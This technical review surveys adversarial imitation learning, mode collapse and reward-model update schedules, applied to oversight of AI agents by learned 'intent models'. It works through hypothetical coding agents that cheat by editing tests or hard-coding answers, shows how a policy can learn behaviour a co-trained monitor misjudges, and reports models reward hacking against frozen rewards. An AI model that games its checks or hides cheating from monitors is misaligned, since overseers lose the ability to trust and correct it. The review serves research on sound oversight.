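Ke and colleagues argue that always going left is often the better failure. If the policy's steering follows a single bell curve, it can't represent both routes, and a curve wide enough to cover both is centred on the tree. They compared every policy in a limited set on two tasks, a choice between three actions and a small grid with a dangerous centre. The policy with the lowest KL(policy to expert) copied one of the expert's modes. The policies that did best on the other two measures fell between the modes, although the Jensen-Shannon result depended on how random the available policies were. Their harder control tasks used demonstrations with a single mode, so those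 results don't show how a policy handles several modes.

A language model can represent any mixture of answers, so it isn't limited to either taking one route or hitting the tree. If it loses modes, the more likely causes are the reward and how training proceeds.

### From collapse to cycling

When the policy always goes left, the best discriminator gives left a D of 1/3 and right a D of 1. Going right would earn a very high reward, but the policy never does it, so it never receives that reward. Even if the policy goes right once in a thousand episodes, about 90 per cent of 100-episode batches will contain no example. A collapse can therefore last a long time even with a perfect discriminator.

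Now suppose that the policy goes left 90 per cent of the time. D is 0.36 for left and 0.83 for right, and GAIL's rewards are 0.44 and 1.79. The effect of these rewards depends on how far the policy moves before the discriminator is refitted. If the policy trains for a long time against a fixed discriminator, it ends up going right almost always. The next discriminator gives left the higher reward, the policy goes back to left, and the cycle repeats. But if the policy shifts by only a few percentage points before each refit, the advantage of going right shrinks as the two routes become equally common, and training settles at half and half.

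Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the same mechanism in image generators. Against a fixed discriminator, a generator does best by producing only the image with the highest score, so each update is a small step towards collapse. They trained a generator to produce points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. It covered only one cluster at a time and kept moving around the circle without settling.

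Their remedy, called unrolling, lets the generator anticipate the discriminator by computing how the discriminator would change over its next few steps and how that change depends on what the generator does now. With ten unrolled steps, the generator soon covered all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues then used images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many the generator produced.

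| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Doubling the discriminator's relative size increased coverage more than unrolling did. But an overseer with few labels has reason to keep the intent model small to prevent overfitting. Unrolling is also hard to transfer to reinforcement learning, because it needs a gradient through the discriminator's future steps. When Metz and colleagues used the anticipated discriminator without that gradient, it worked less well. Better losses may make unrolling unnecessary, since Huang and colleagues' generator later covered all 1,000 types in a similar test.

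Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, suggest that a generator can return to a cluster it was trained to leave because the discriminator forgets that the cluster was overused. The discriminator trains only on the generator's latest output, and neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Liang and colleagues penalised changes to the discriminator's most important weights, which improved the generation of both images and text. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, also link forgetting to collapse and find that forgetting can prevent training from converging.

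### Rewarding the policy for being readable

Another remedy gives the policy a random code at the start of each episode and rewards it if a second network can recover the code from its behaviour. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, add this term to GAIL's reward:

w · log Q(c | s, a)

where c is the code, Q is the second network's estimate of its probability, and w is a weight. Suppose there are two equally likely codes. If the policy always goes left, its behaviour reveals nothing about the code, so Q can do no better than 0.5 and the term is −0.69w. If it goes left under one code and right under the other, Q approaches 1 and the term approaches 0. The code also lets a policy with bell-curve steering represent both routes, because the curve can have a different centre for each code.

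Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 80 recorded human drives, in which the driver overtook another car on the left or right. GAIL without the extra term overtook on the right and then swerved left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one moment at a time. A policy can match most of the moments in the expert's drives without matching any whole drive.

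With the codes, the policy learned to overtake on either side. Without labels, the second network also assigned 81.9 per cent of the moments in the expert's drives to the correct side. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a standard clustering method gave 55.4 per cent. This measures how well the network classifies the expert's driving, which is only indirect evidence of how evenly the policy splits its overtaking between the two sides.

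Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017). They mixed unlabelled demonstrations of different tasks and compared training with and without the reward for readability.

| Demonstrations | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching 2 targets | 1 target | Both targets |
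| Arm reaching 4 targets | 2 targets | All 4, or 2 with a continuous code |
| Two-legged walker running forwards, running backwards and jumping | Jumping only | All three |
| Humanoid running forwards, running backwards and balancing | Balancing only | All three, but running backwards less well than the expert |

Hausman and colleagues call the code an "intention". Their second network is a kind of intent model whose labels are always correct. It rewards the policy for being readable, whereas an intent penalty rewards the policy for hiding a bad goal. A high or rising loss in this network is also a warning of collapse, because it means the policy is probably doing the same thing whatever the code.

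Any visible difference in behaviour earns the reward, even if no demonstrator showed it. In one test, the demonstrations reached a single target in one consistent way, but the arm learned two different paths to it, one for each code. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later tested existing methods with hidden codes and found that they did not imitate the individual modes properly.

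### Measured coverage in motion models

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE*, applied the idea to a simulated gladiator with a sword and shield. They used 187 motion clips, about half an hour of motion, and trained the policy for the equivalent of ten years. The code is a point on a sphere. Besides the reward for readability, a second term requires actions to differ more when their codes differ more.

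To measure coverage, they ran the policy 1,000 times with random codes and matched each run to the most similar clip. With the full method, the runs were spread fairly evenly over the clips. Without the two extra terms, a large share of runs matched a single clip of a person standing idle. They also changed the code partway through each run and counted which clips the policy could move between. The policy trained with the full method made about 10 per cent of all possible transitions, and those trained without the extra terms made far fewer. The matching always returns some clip, however poor the resemblance, so it measures how widely the runs are spread over the clips but not how well they reproduce them.

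The lost variety also made the policy less useful. Peng and colleagues trained a second policy to perform tasks by choosing codes for the first. The second policy scored 0.82 out of 1 at knocking over a target. Removing the reward for readability lowered the score to 0.50, removing only the other term made little difference, and removing both lowered it to 0.21.

More recent robotics work often gives the discriminator the code as well. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) reports that AMP, the descendant of GAIL that Diwan and colleagues studied, tends to collapse when the demonstrations contain several behaviours. The paper's discriminator therefore also checks whether the motion fits the commanded skill. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses a similar discriminator to encourage its policies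 to cover the motion data.

Other researchers train a separate discriminator for each skill. *SkillX* (2026) does this for humanoid football, because a shared discriminator gives ambiguous guidance about style. *Push the Limit* (2026) uses four discriminators for a sprinting robot, and *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses one for each direction in which its robot can dodge. In the tree example, a discriminator for "right" would compare the policy only with the expert's right turns, so a policy that always went left would score badly whenever it was told to go right. To use this method, someone has to sort the demonstrations by skill first.

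Training a separate discriminator for each motion a robot has to copy may not stop its policy from narrowing to a few behaviours. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with a four-legged robot in *Generalized Animal Imitator*. The discriminators helped at first, but later their guidance was not detailed enough, which led to mode collapse and unstable training. Yang and colleagues added a reward for matching the joint angles in the recording, and gave it more weight when the average discriminator reward was low. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) also describes adversarial feedback as too coarse. Its policy learns by copying the actions of a controller that can already follow the recordings.

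There is some evidence against narrowing. *MaskAdapt* (2026) measured how evenly a policy visits the frames of its reference motions, on a scale from 0 (collapse) to 1 (broad coverage). Ordinary AMP scored 0.91, the highest of the methods compared. The scale uses entropy, so a policy can score high while missing many frames. If the score is entropy divided by its maximum, as is usual, a policy that visited 546 of 1,000 frames equally often and never visited the rest would also score 0.91. Even that policy would cover far more of the motions than one that only stands idle.

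*Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) explains how a discriminator can preserve variety. A policy may end up copying only the part of a motion that earns a high reward. If the discriminator keeps training, it learns to reject this partial copy, and the policy has to change its behaviour to earn reward. The discriminator also receives several successive states instead of one transition, so the policy can't keep repeating one safe piece of the motion. A discriminator given a long enough sequence would probably also have flagged the car that overtook on the right and then swerved left.

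### What remains after a penalty

A discriminator can preserve variety because it compares how often the policy and the expert produce each behaviour. If the policy overuses an acceptable behaviour, the score for that behaviour falls. An intent model estimates which goal a behaviour serves, so an honest behaviour keeps its good score however common it becomes. The intent model's penalty removes some behaviours but doesn't encourage the policy to use the full range of acceptable ones. The task reward and the entropy bonus determine which acceptable behaviours remain.

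With an entropy bonus of weight β, the best policy for a single decision gives each behaviour b a probability proportional to

exp((R(b) − λ · c(b)) / β)

Suppose the coding agent can edit the tests, patch the faulty line, rewrite the function or ask the user what the code should do. Let β be 0.1 and λ be 2. The table shows how often the agent takes each action under three intent models. The first imposes no penalty. The second assigns the bad goal a probability of 0.95 when the agent edits the tests. The third does the same, and also assigns the bad goal a probability of 0.1 when the agent rewrites the function.

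| Behaviour | Task reward after effort | No penalty | Penalty on editing | Slight suspicion of rewriting too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | 0.9 | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch the line | 0.7 | 11% | 67% | 84% |
| Rewrite the function | 0.6 | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Ask the user | 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 11% |

The penalty on editing stops the cheating but doesn't change the balance among the honest behaviours, with patching 2.7 times as common as rewriting both before and after. With β at 0.02, the agent would patch the line more than 99 per cent of the time. The third intent model does more damage, since a suspicion of only 0.1 cuts honest rewriting from 24 to 4 per cent and nothing in the objective reverses the drop.

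Demonstrations would supply the missing pull towards rarer methods. If the demonstrators used the three honest methods equally often, a discriminator trained to distinguish their behaviour from the second policy's would give logits of about −0.7 for patching, 0.3 for rewriting and 1.3 for asking, so the policy's rarest method would get the highest reward. An overseer could add such a discriminator alongside the intent penalty, but it would add its own instability and pull the agent towards the demonstrators' habits.

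Language-model training often includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the reference model's range of behaviour. The penalty usually measures KL(policy ‖ reference), which is only 0.69 nats when the policy drops one of two behaviours that the reference model produces equally often. With a penalty weight of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 for one behaviour is enough to push the other's probability below 1 per cent.

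In the motion experiments, Peng and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on the task reward alone, without demonstrations to constrain how they moved. These policies scored 0.67 at moving to a target location, compared with 0.45 for the full method, but their movements were jerky and unnatural.

A coding agent may need only one reliable, honest way of fixing bugs. The danger is that it narrows to a behaviour the intent model can't detect. Suppose the agent can also hard-code the expected answers, which is worth 0.85 and draws no penalty. Penalising edits to the tests would then raise the share of episodes in which it hard-codes answers from about 34 per cent to about 75 per cent.

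## How often the learned model is updated, and on which data

When the coding agent switches from editing the tests to hard-coding the answers, it produces episodes that the intent model was not trained on. Whether the intent model adapts depends on when the overseer updates it. The overseer can train the model once and freeze it, retrain it in rounds separated by long stretches of policy training, or update it at every step. An overseer who keeps updating the model also has to choose whether to train it on the policy's latest behaviour alone or on a mixture of new and old behaviour.

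If the learned model is frozen, its errors stay the same, and the policy has the whole training run to find them. Constantly training the model on the policy's latest behaviour corrects those errors, but the model forgets earlier corrections, so an old exploit can work again. Since 2025, several groups have tried such schedules on language models. Their learned models judge whether an answer is good or resembles a teacher's, not what goal lies behind it, but the feedback loop with the policy is the same.

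### Frozen models

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its score on that model almost always rises, but its true quality usually improves only for a while and then often gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimization.

A direct comparison of frozen and co-trained models comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and had only its written answers to learn from. Their method, generative adversarial distillation, is close to GAIL. A discriminator gives each answer a score s and learns by minimising

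−log σ(s_teacher − s_student)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the teacher's answer outscores the student's answer to the same prompt. The student's reward is its own score.

For the frozen version, the researchers first trained the student to copy the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then paused its training and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was reward hacking. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the teacher's averaged about 330. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

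Some drift remained even with co-training. The three Qwen students' answers started out about as long as the teacher's and ended 26 to 33 per cent longer on held-out prompts. Ye and colleagues also chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. Co-training also needed a warm-up. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with a judge model under the full method, but 49.0 without a warm-up for the discriminator. That was slightly below the 49.2 of a student trained only to copy the teacher.

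Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, saw a frozen model fail on mathematics. Their reward model compares a solution with a reference answer, and it was right on 89 per cent of a standard test, more than a rival six times its size. A small Llama model trained against the frozen version still got worse, with its average over five sets of problems falling from 38.5 to 24.8 per cent. A Qwen model fell on all five sets, and on olympiad problems it went from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. (Hong and colleagues give the Qwen model's average after training as 38.9 per cent, but the five scores they list average 29.2.)

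The Qwen model's accuracy collapsed around step 120, just as its reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1. When Hong and colleagues updated the reward model at every step, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the Qwen model's average rose from about 55 to 58.0 per cent.

The reward model's test accuracy of 89 per cent gave no protection because the test used ordinary solutions by other models. A policy in training moves towards the solutions that score highest, including those the reward model wrongly accepts.

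Frozen rewards do not always fail this way. With many motion clips, Diwan and colleagues' frozen energy function did about as well as a co-trained discriminator, possibly because its training had included heavily distorted motions. An overseer could similarly train an intent model on many deliberately bad agents before freezing it, but the training would cover only the kinds of bad agent that someone had thought of.

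### Retraining in rounds

Developers who train language models on human preferences often use iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they retrain the reward model several times. In each round, they collect new judgements on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on those judgements, and train the policy against it. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for repeated refitting applies here too, since each round's data depend on how strongly the policy reacted to the last reward model.

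Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the true reward throughout. In the first round, the true reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached roughly 200. In later rounds it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting they tested.

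They also compared three sets of training data for the reward model: only the latest round, a sample drawn from all rounds but no larger than a single round, and everything collected so far. Using everything worked best. The mixed sample was only slightly better than the latest round alone, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from having more data rather than from including old behaviour.

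Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When the policy carried on from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with newly trained reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for it to discover better ones. Starting from a blend of earlier policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

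If this carries over to intent penalties, an overseer who discovers in the third round that the agent has been cheating since the first should return to a version from before the cheating began. A better intent model may not correct the current agent, because that agent now rarely tries anything honest. Going back means losing the useful things the agent has learned since. The experiment used a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million, far smaller than current systems, and larger reward models did help policies that started from blended weights.

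*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties to it. At intervals during training, a language model reads recent answers and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage. It writes a penalty for each pattern, and a judge model applies the penalties to every answer.

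Baldo and colleagues tested training with and without the added penalties on clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The bad habits spread to most answers and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. The penalties allowed longer training and improved the results. They still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the habits it had found, so one round of retraining evidently had not fixed everything.

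### Updating at every step

Updating the discriminator at every step leaves the policy little time to exploit any one error, but it risks the forgetting that Thanh-Tung and Tran linked to mode collapse.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect with generated images of handwritten digits. They drew 70,000 images from a generator at successive stages of its training and trained a discriminator on each set in turn. After training on a new set, the discriminator was much worse at recognising the previous one. The test was harsher than normal training, in which the images change gradually.

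The same thing can happen with text. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give the example of a student that can answer a prompt correctly, invent an answer or refuse unhelpfully. If an update switches the student from inventing answers to refusing, the discriminator's new examples are all refusals. These teach it little about invented answers, which the student could easily go back to.

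*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes such a cycle in language models trained to reason, using only expert answers as training data. Its method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic.

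One remedy was a replay buffer, which stored all the policy's past answers and supplied half of the critic's examples. With the buffer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. Without it, the model solved 35.4 per cent, no better than the 35.7 per cent solved by a model trained only to copy the expert answers. Removing the critic's written reasoning lowered the score almost as much.

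With the buffer, training was steady on mathematics but not on poetry. On poetry, the rewards of both sides and the score on held-out prompts swung back and forth, although the score rose overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good. They also note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. An intent model that behaved like this would penalise the same conduct much more heavily at some times than at others.

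### Mixing old and new behaviour

Ma and colleagues tested how much replay adds to generative adversarial distillation. They trained two students, a Qwen model and a Llama model, using GPT-5 answers released by Ye and colleagues as the teacher's answers. Their replay pool holds 4,096 past comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer, and new comparisons replace the oldest. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the pool, but the batch size is unchanged, so the discriminator does no extra training. The student still learns only from its own new answers.

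As in GAIL, the discriminator's best possible score is the logarithm of a ratio. For an answer y to a given prompt, it is

log(τ(y) / q(y)) + constant

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer and q is the probability of the same answer among the discriminator's examples of student work. Changing the mixture of examples therefore changes the reward.

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. With only fresh examples, the score of A exceeds that of B by

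log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Suppose also that recent students, whose answers fill the pool, gave A and B equally often. A half-and-half mixture then contains 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01

A still scores higher, but the reward reacts less to one sudden change in the student.

The pool also works against forgetting. The discriminator's total loss is half its loss on fresh comparisons plus half its loss on old ones, and neither half can be negative, so the total can't be low if the discriminator does badly on the old comparisons.

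With the pool, the students' average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and on which of three judge models scored it. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. These combinations are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers, but Ma and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per student.

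They also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the current student's, measured just before each of 748 updates.

| Discriminator accuracy | Fresh examples only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below chance | 6 | 1 |

The pool made training smoother, but these figures come from a single run of each method. Each student also produced its own answers, so the figures reflect both the student and the discriminator. The discriminator's accuracy averaged near 0.9, so neither student came close to matching its teacher. Ma and colleagues therefore found stability while the student still lagged behind its teacher, not at an equilibrium where the two matched.

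#### The drawbacks of old data

Old examples also bias the reward. In the example above, suppose the student now matches the teacher, giving A 80 per cent of the time, while the pool is still evenly split. Fresh examples alone would give a gap of zero, so the reward wouldn't push the student to change. The mixture gives a gap of about 0.77 in favour of A, which pushes the student to give A more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the error in the reward only if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. Their pool covers only the last 16 steps, and the student can't change much in that time.

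For an intent model, the bias would come from a change in how common cheating is. In the earlier coding example, where agents cheated in half of all episodes, an agent that opened the test file had a 0.82 probability of cheating. If agents now cheat in only 5 per cent of episodes, the correct probability is 0.19. An intent model trained on equal parts old and new episodes would estimate it at 0.63 and penalise honest agents for reading the tests. The overseer could correct this by giving less weight to the old cheating episodes, but would need fresh labels to know how common cheating now is.

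The length of the memory also matters. A 16-step pool doesn't protect against a cheat that disappears and returns 200 steps later. Keeping every past example avoids that problem but leaves few examples of each cheat in the training data. If a cheat appeared in every episode for 10 steps out of 1,000, and half of the training examples are drawn evenly from the whole history, that cheat makes up only 0.5 per cent of the examples. An overseer might do better to keep a permanent set of labelled examples for each known cheat and draw equally from each set.

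Replay also can't make up for a policy that barely learns. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a robot-arm controller to put objects on a plate, using a fixed set of teacher recordings. In the first version, the discriminator distinguished the teacher's behaviour from the controller's almost perfectly, and the controller succeeded in 25.4 per cent of trials, compared with 26.2 per cent before training. A later version replayed the last four batches of the controller's behaviour and included several other changes. The discriminator's accuracy fell to a healthier 78 per cent, but the controller's success rate was 26.2 per cent, the same as before training. Success rose to 68.8 per cent in a run with the same discriminator settings and a policy learning rate 25 times as high.

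The runs also differed in length and covered only one task and one controller, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. In another run, Zhu and Wang replaced the reward with random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42 per cent, so a temporary rise in success is weak evidence that a reward works.

### Updating only when the policy catches up

The overseer can also time updates according to the policy's progress. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded it for harmony alone, it repeated a few simple chords that fitted almost anything. They introduced a discriminator that compares the model's chords with those in real songs, and added GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), to the harmony reward.

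For the first 200 steps, the discriminator was updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it was updated only when its reward to the policy, averaged over the last three policy updates, was above 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a discriminator output (D) of about 0.63, so updates resumed only when the discriminator classified the policy's chords as real more often than not. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated only 67 times, including 27 times after the first 200 steps.

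The model scored 26.6 on a measure of variety with the discriminator and 20.8 without it, while real songs scored 27.9. Its harmony was also slightly better with the discriminator. Wu and colleagues did not test the full method with a different update schedule, so they did not show that the timing also helped. The discriminator didn't prevent every form of reward hacking. When the researchers removed a set of hand-written penalties, the model learned to produce sequences that weren't valid chords.

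An intent-penalty loop could use a similar trigger and update the intent model whenever the average penalty drops below some level. A low penalty can mean either honesty or undetected cheating, so the overseer would also have to label some new episodes carefully at that point.

### The supply of correct labels

Every schedule except freezing needs correct labels on behaviour that did not exist when the run began. The experiments got theirs from different places.

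| Experiment | When the learned model changes | Source of labels on new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from GPT-5 | Every step, with or without a pool | Which model wrote the answer |
| Reasoning from expert answers | Every step, half from all past answers | Whether the expert or the policy wrote it |
| Music accompaniment | When the policy's reward passes a threshold | Whether the chords come from a real song |
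| Cooper | Every step | A rule-based answer checker |
| Iterated RLHF | Once per round | A large reward model standing in for people |
| Evolving penalties | New penalties at intervals | A language model that reads the answers |

In the first three, labeling is automatic and always correct, because the training program tracks where each piece of text or music came from. However much the student changes, its answers are no harder to label. But the labels record only who produced something, so if the teacher cheats, the discriminator rewards the student for cheating in the same way.

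Cooper needs solutions labelled correct or incorrect, but its rule-based checker is reliable only when it accepts a solution. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct. It rejected many correct solutions because of their format, and about 28 per cent of its rejections were mistakes. Hong and colleagues therefore use the checker to find correct solutions among those the current policy generates. To get incorrect ones, they have a language model alter a correct solution until the checker rejects it. This means the reward model never trains on the policy's own exploits as examples of bad solutions, but updating it still prevented the collapse.

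The checker also worked nearly as well alone. When Hong and colleagues used it directly as the reward, the Qwen model averaged 57.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent with the co-trained reward model. An overseer with an equally reliable check on an agent's goals could base the penalty on that check and would hardly need an intent model.

Updating the intent model on episodes it labeled itself, with no outside check, can leave the overseer worse off than keeping the model frozen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge and that outside human preference data remain necessary. The earlier coding example suggests why. The intent model there gave a probability of only 0.11 to cheating that didn't involve opening the test file. If the overseer labels episodes by whether that probability is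 above 0.5, all such cheating goes into the next training set as honest. The updated model then gives it an even lower probability, and the penalty falls further.

Collecting careful labels at every step would be impractical. Ma and colleagues' schedule uses 128 fresh comparisons per step, or about 96,000 over 748 steps, whereas Beigi and colleagues worked with a few hundred trusted judgements in total. Retraining in rounds requires fewer labels. Wolf and colleagues collected judgements on 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds, or 4,000 in total. But the policy can then exploit the current model for thousands of steps between rounds.

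With only a few labels, the overseer can also miss a new way of cheating while it is still rare. If the cheat appears in 1 per cent of episodes and the overseer labels 100 at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it. The overseer needs about 300 labels for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example. It could improve the odds by first labelling the episodes with the highest total reward, since a cheat spreads only if it earns more than the alternatives.

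## Co-adaptation: what a fresh detector finds when the co-trained one reports nothing

An overseer who has few careful labels and judges a run by the intent model's own scores may be misled. Training rewarded the policy for lowering those scores, so a low average penalty may mean only that the policy has found behaviour that this model misjudges. Two learners have co-adapted when they fit each other so closely that good scores between them may not hold on an outside test.

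Suppose the overseer thinks the agent is equally likely to have become honest or to have learned to hide its cheating. The intent model raises no alarm with probability 0.95 if the agent is honest and 0.90 if it is hiding, because training rewarded hiding from this model. The lack of an alarm therefore raises the odds of honesty from 1 to only 1.06. A fresh detector, trained after or outside the run and never used as a reward, might miss the hidden cheating with probability 0.4. The lack of an alarm from that detector would raise the odds to about 2.4.

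### A classifier trained after the run

The closest measurements come from attempts to remove personal information from a neural network's representation of text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted a network to classify tweets without using the writer's race, gender or age. An encoder turns each tweet into a vector (a list of numbers). A classifier uses the vector for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet originally contained a happy or an unhappy emoji. An adversary is trained to predict the writer's race from the same vector.

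With h(x) for the vector, y for the correct answer to the main task, z for the attribute and L for the loss, the objectives are

adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)
encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z)

where λ is the weight on making the adversary fail. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary carries this out. It passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by −λ, so the same signal that improves the adversary changes the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

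Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing the writer's race would be right 50 per cent of the time. The race labels are estimates based on the writer's location and wording. After 50 passes through 166,000 tweets, the adversary was right on 49.0 per cent of a separate set, so the vectors no longer seemed to contain information about race. They then stopped training the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design, on the same tweets, to predict race from the finished vectors. It was right 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

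The table shows the accuracy of such fresh classifiers on four combinations of task and attribute.

| Main task | Attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

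The co-trained adversary's accuracy ended near 50 per cent in all four cases, so it did not show that adversarial training had removed about 59 per cent of the above-chance accuracy for race in the sentiment task but only 16 per cent for gender.

To test whether the encoder had memorised how to clean the training tweets in particular, Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh classifiers on 90 per cent of those tweets and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were still right 58 to 64 per cent of the time, so memorisation does not explain the gap. A better explanation may be that the adversary has to fit an encoder that changes at every step, partly to undo what the adversary has just learned, whereas the fresh classifier trains on a fixed encoder. Diwan and colleagues' discriminator likewise reached perfect accuracy once they paused the walking policy.

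Some of the remaining information was in rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times and found that tweets the fresh classifiers reliably got right contained rarer words than tweets on which they did no better than chance. They suspect these words appeared too rarely for training to neutralise them. An intent model could miss a rare way of cheating for the same reason.

### Stronger adversaries

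Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap by strengthening the adversary. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy for the best setting of each kind.

| Adversary during training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Higher weight λ | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

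No method worked best for all three attributes, and combining the methods did not improve results further. Neither restarting the adversary at intervals nor giving it a head start helped. Stronger adversarial training also hurt performance on the main task. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the network failed to learn the main task at all.

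Elazar and Goldberg gave the two sentiments different mixes of races, so that race was correlated with sentiment. Fresh classifiers then predicted race with 64 to 69 per cent accuracy when the adversary was larger, compared with 61 per cent when it was the standard size. An agent's goal is usually correlated with its task reward in the same way, because cheating increases the reward.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had already run into the training problem when they tried to hide gender in census records and remove text from photographs. They blamed an "unstable dynamic between actor and adversary", where the actor is the network that produces the representation. Like a discriminator in imitation learning, the adversary could be too good or too poor to guide the actor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90 per cent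 and pausing the actor when that accuracy fell below 60 per cent, which sometimes improved the results. Such a rule keeps the adversary's accuracy within a chosen range, which makes it an even poorer measure of how much information remains.

### Edits that stop at the boundary

In *InfoScrub*, Wang, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) trained an image editor to reverse one attribute of a face photograph, such as blond hair, and leave the rest alone. A discriminator judged whether each edit had worked. When the discriminator had trained only on real photographs, the editor could fool it by removing one telltale region, such as the bridge of a pair of glasses. The editor also tended to stop just past the discriminator's decision boundary, where the discriminator was confident that the hair was no longer blond but a person could not tell.

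To measure this, Wang and colleagues used a larger classifier trained separately on real photographs. Averaged over ten attributes, it still recognised the original attribute in 37 per cent of the edited photographs. When they also trained the discriminator on the editor's output, the average rose to 47 per cent, with worse results on seven of the ten attributes. Co-training had prevented collapse in the distillation and mathematics experiments, but here it did worse on an outside test than leaving the discriminator alone. Wang and colleagues then reduced the average to 15 per cent by using two co-trained classifiers, one for edits that remove an attribute and one for edits that add it. Each classifier has a tighter boundary, which pushes the editor to complete the edit.

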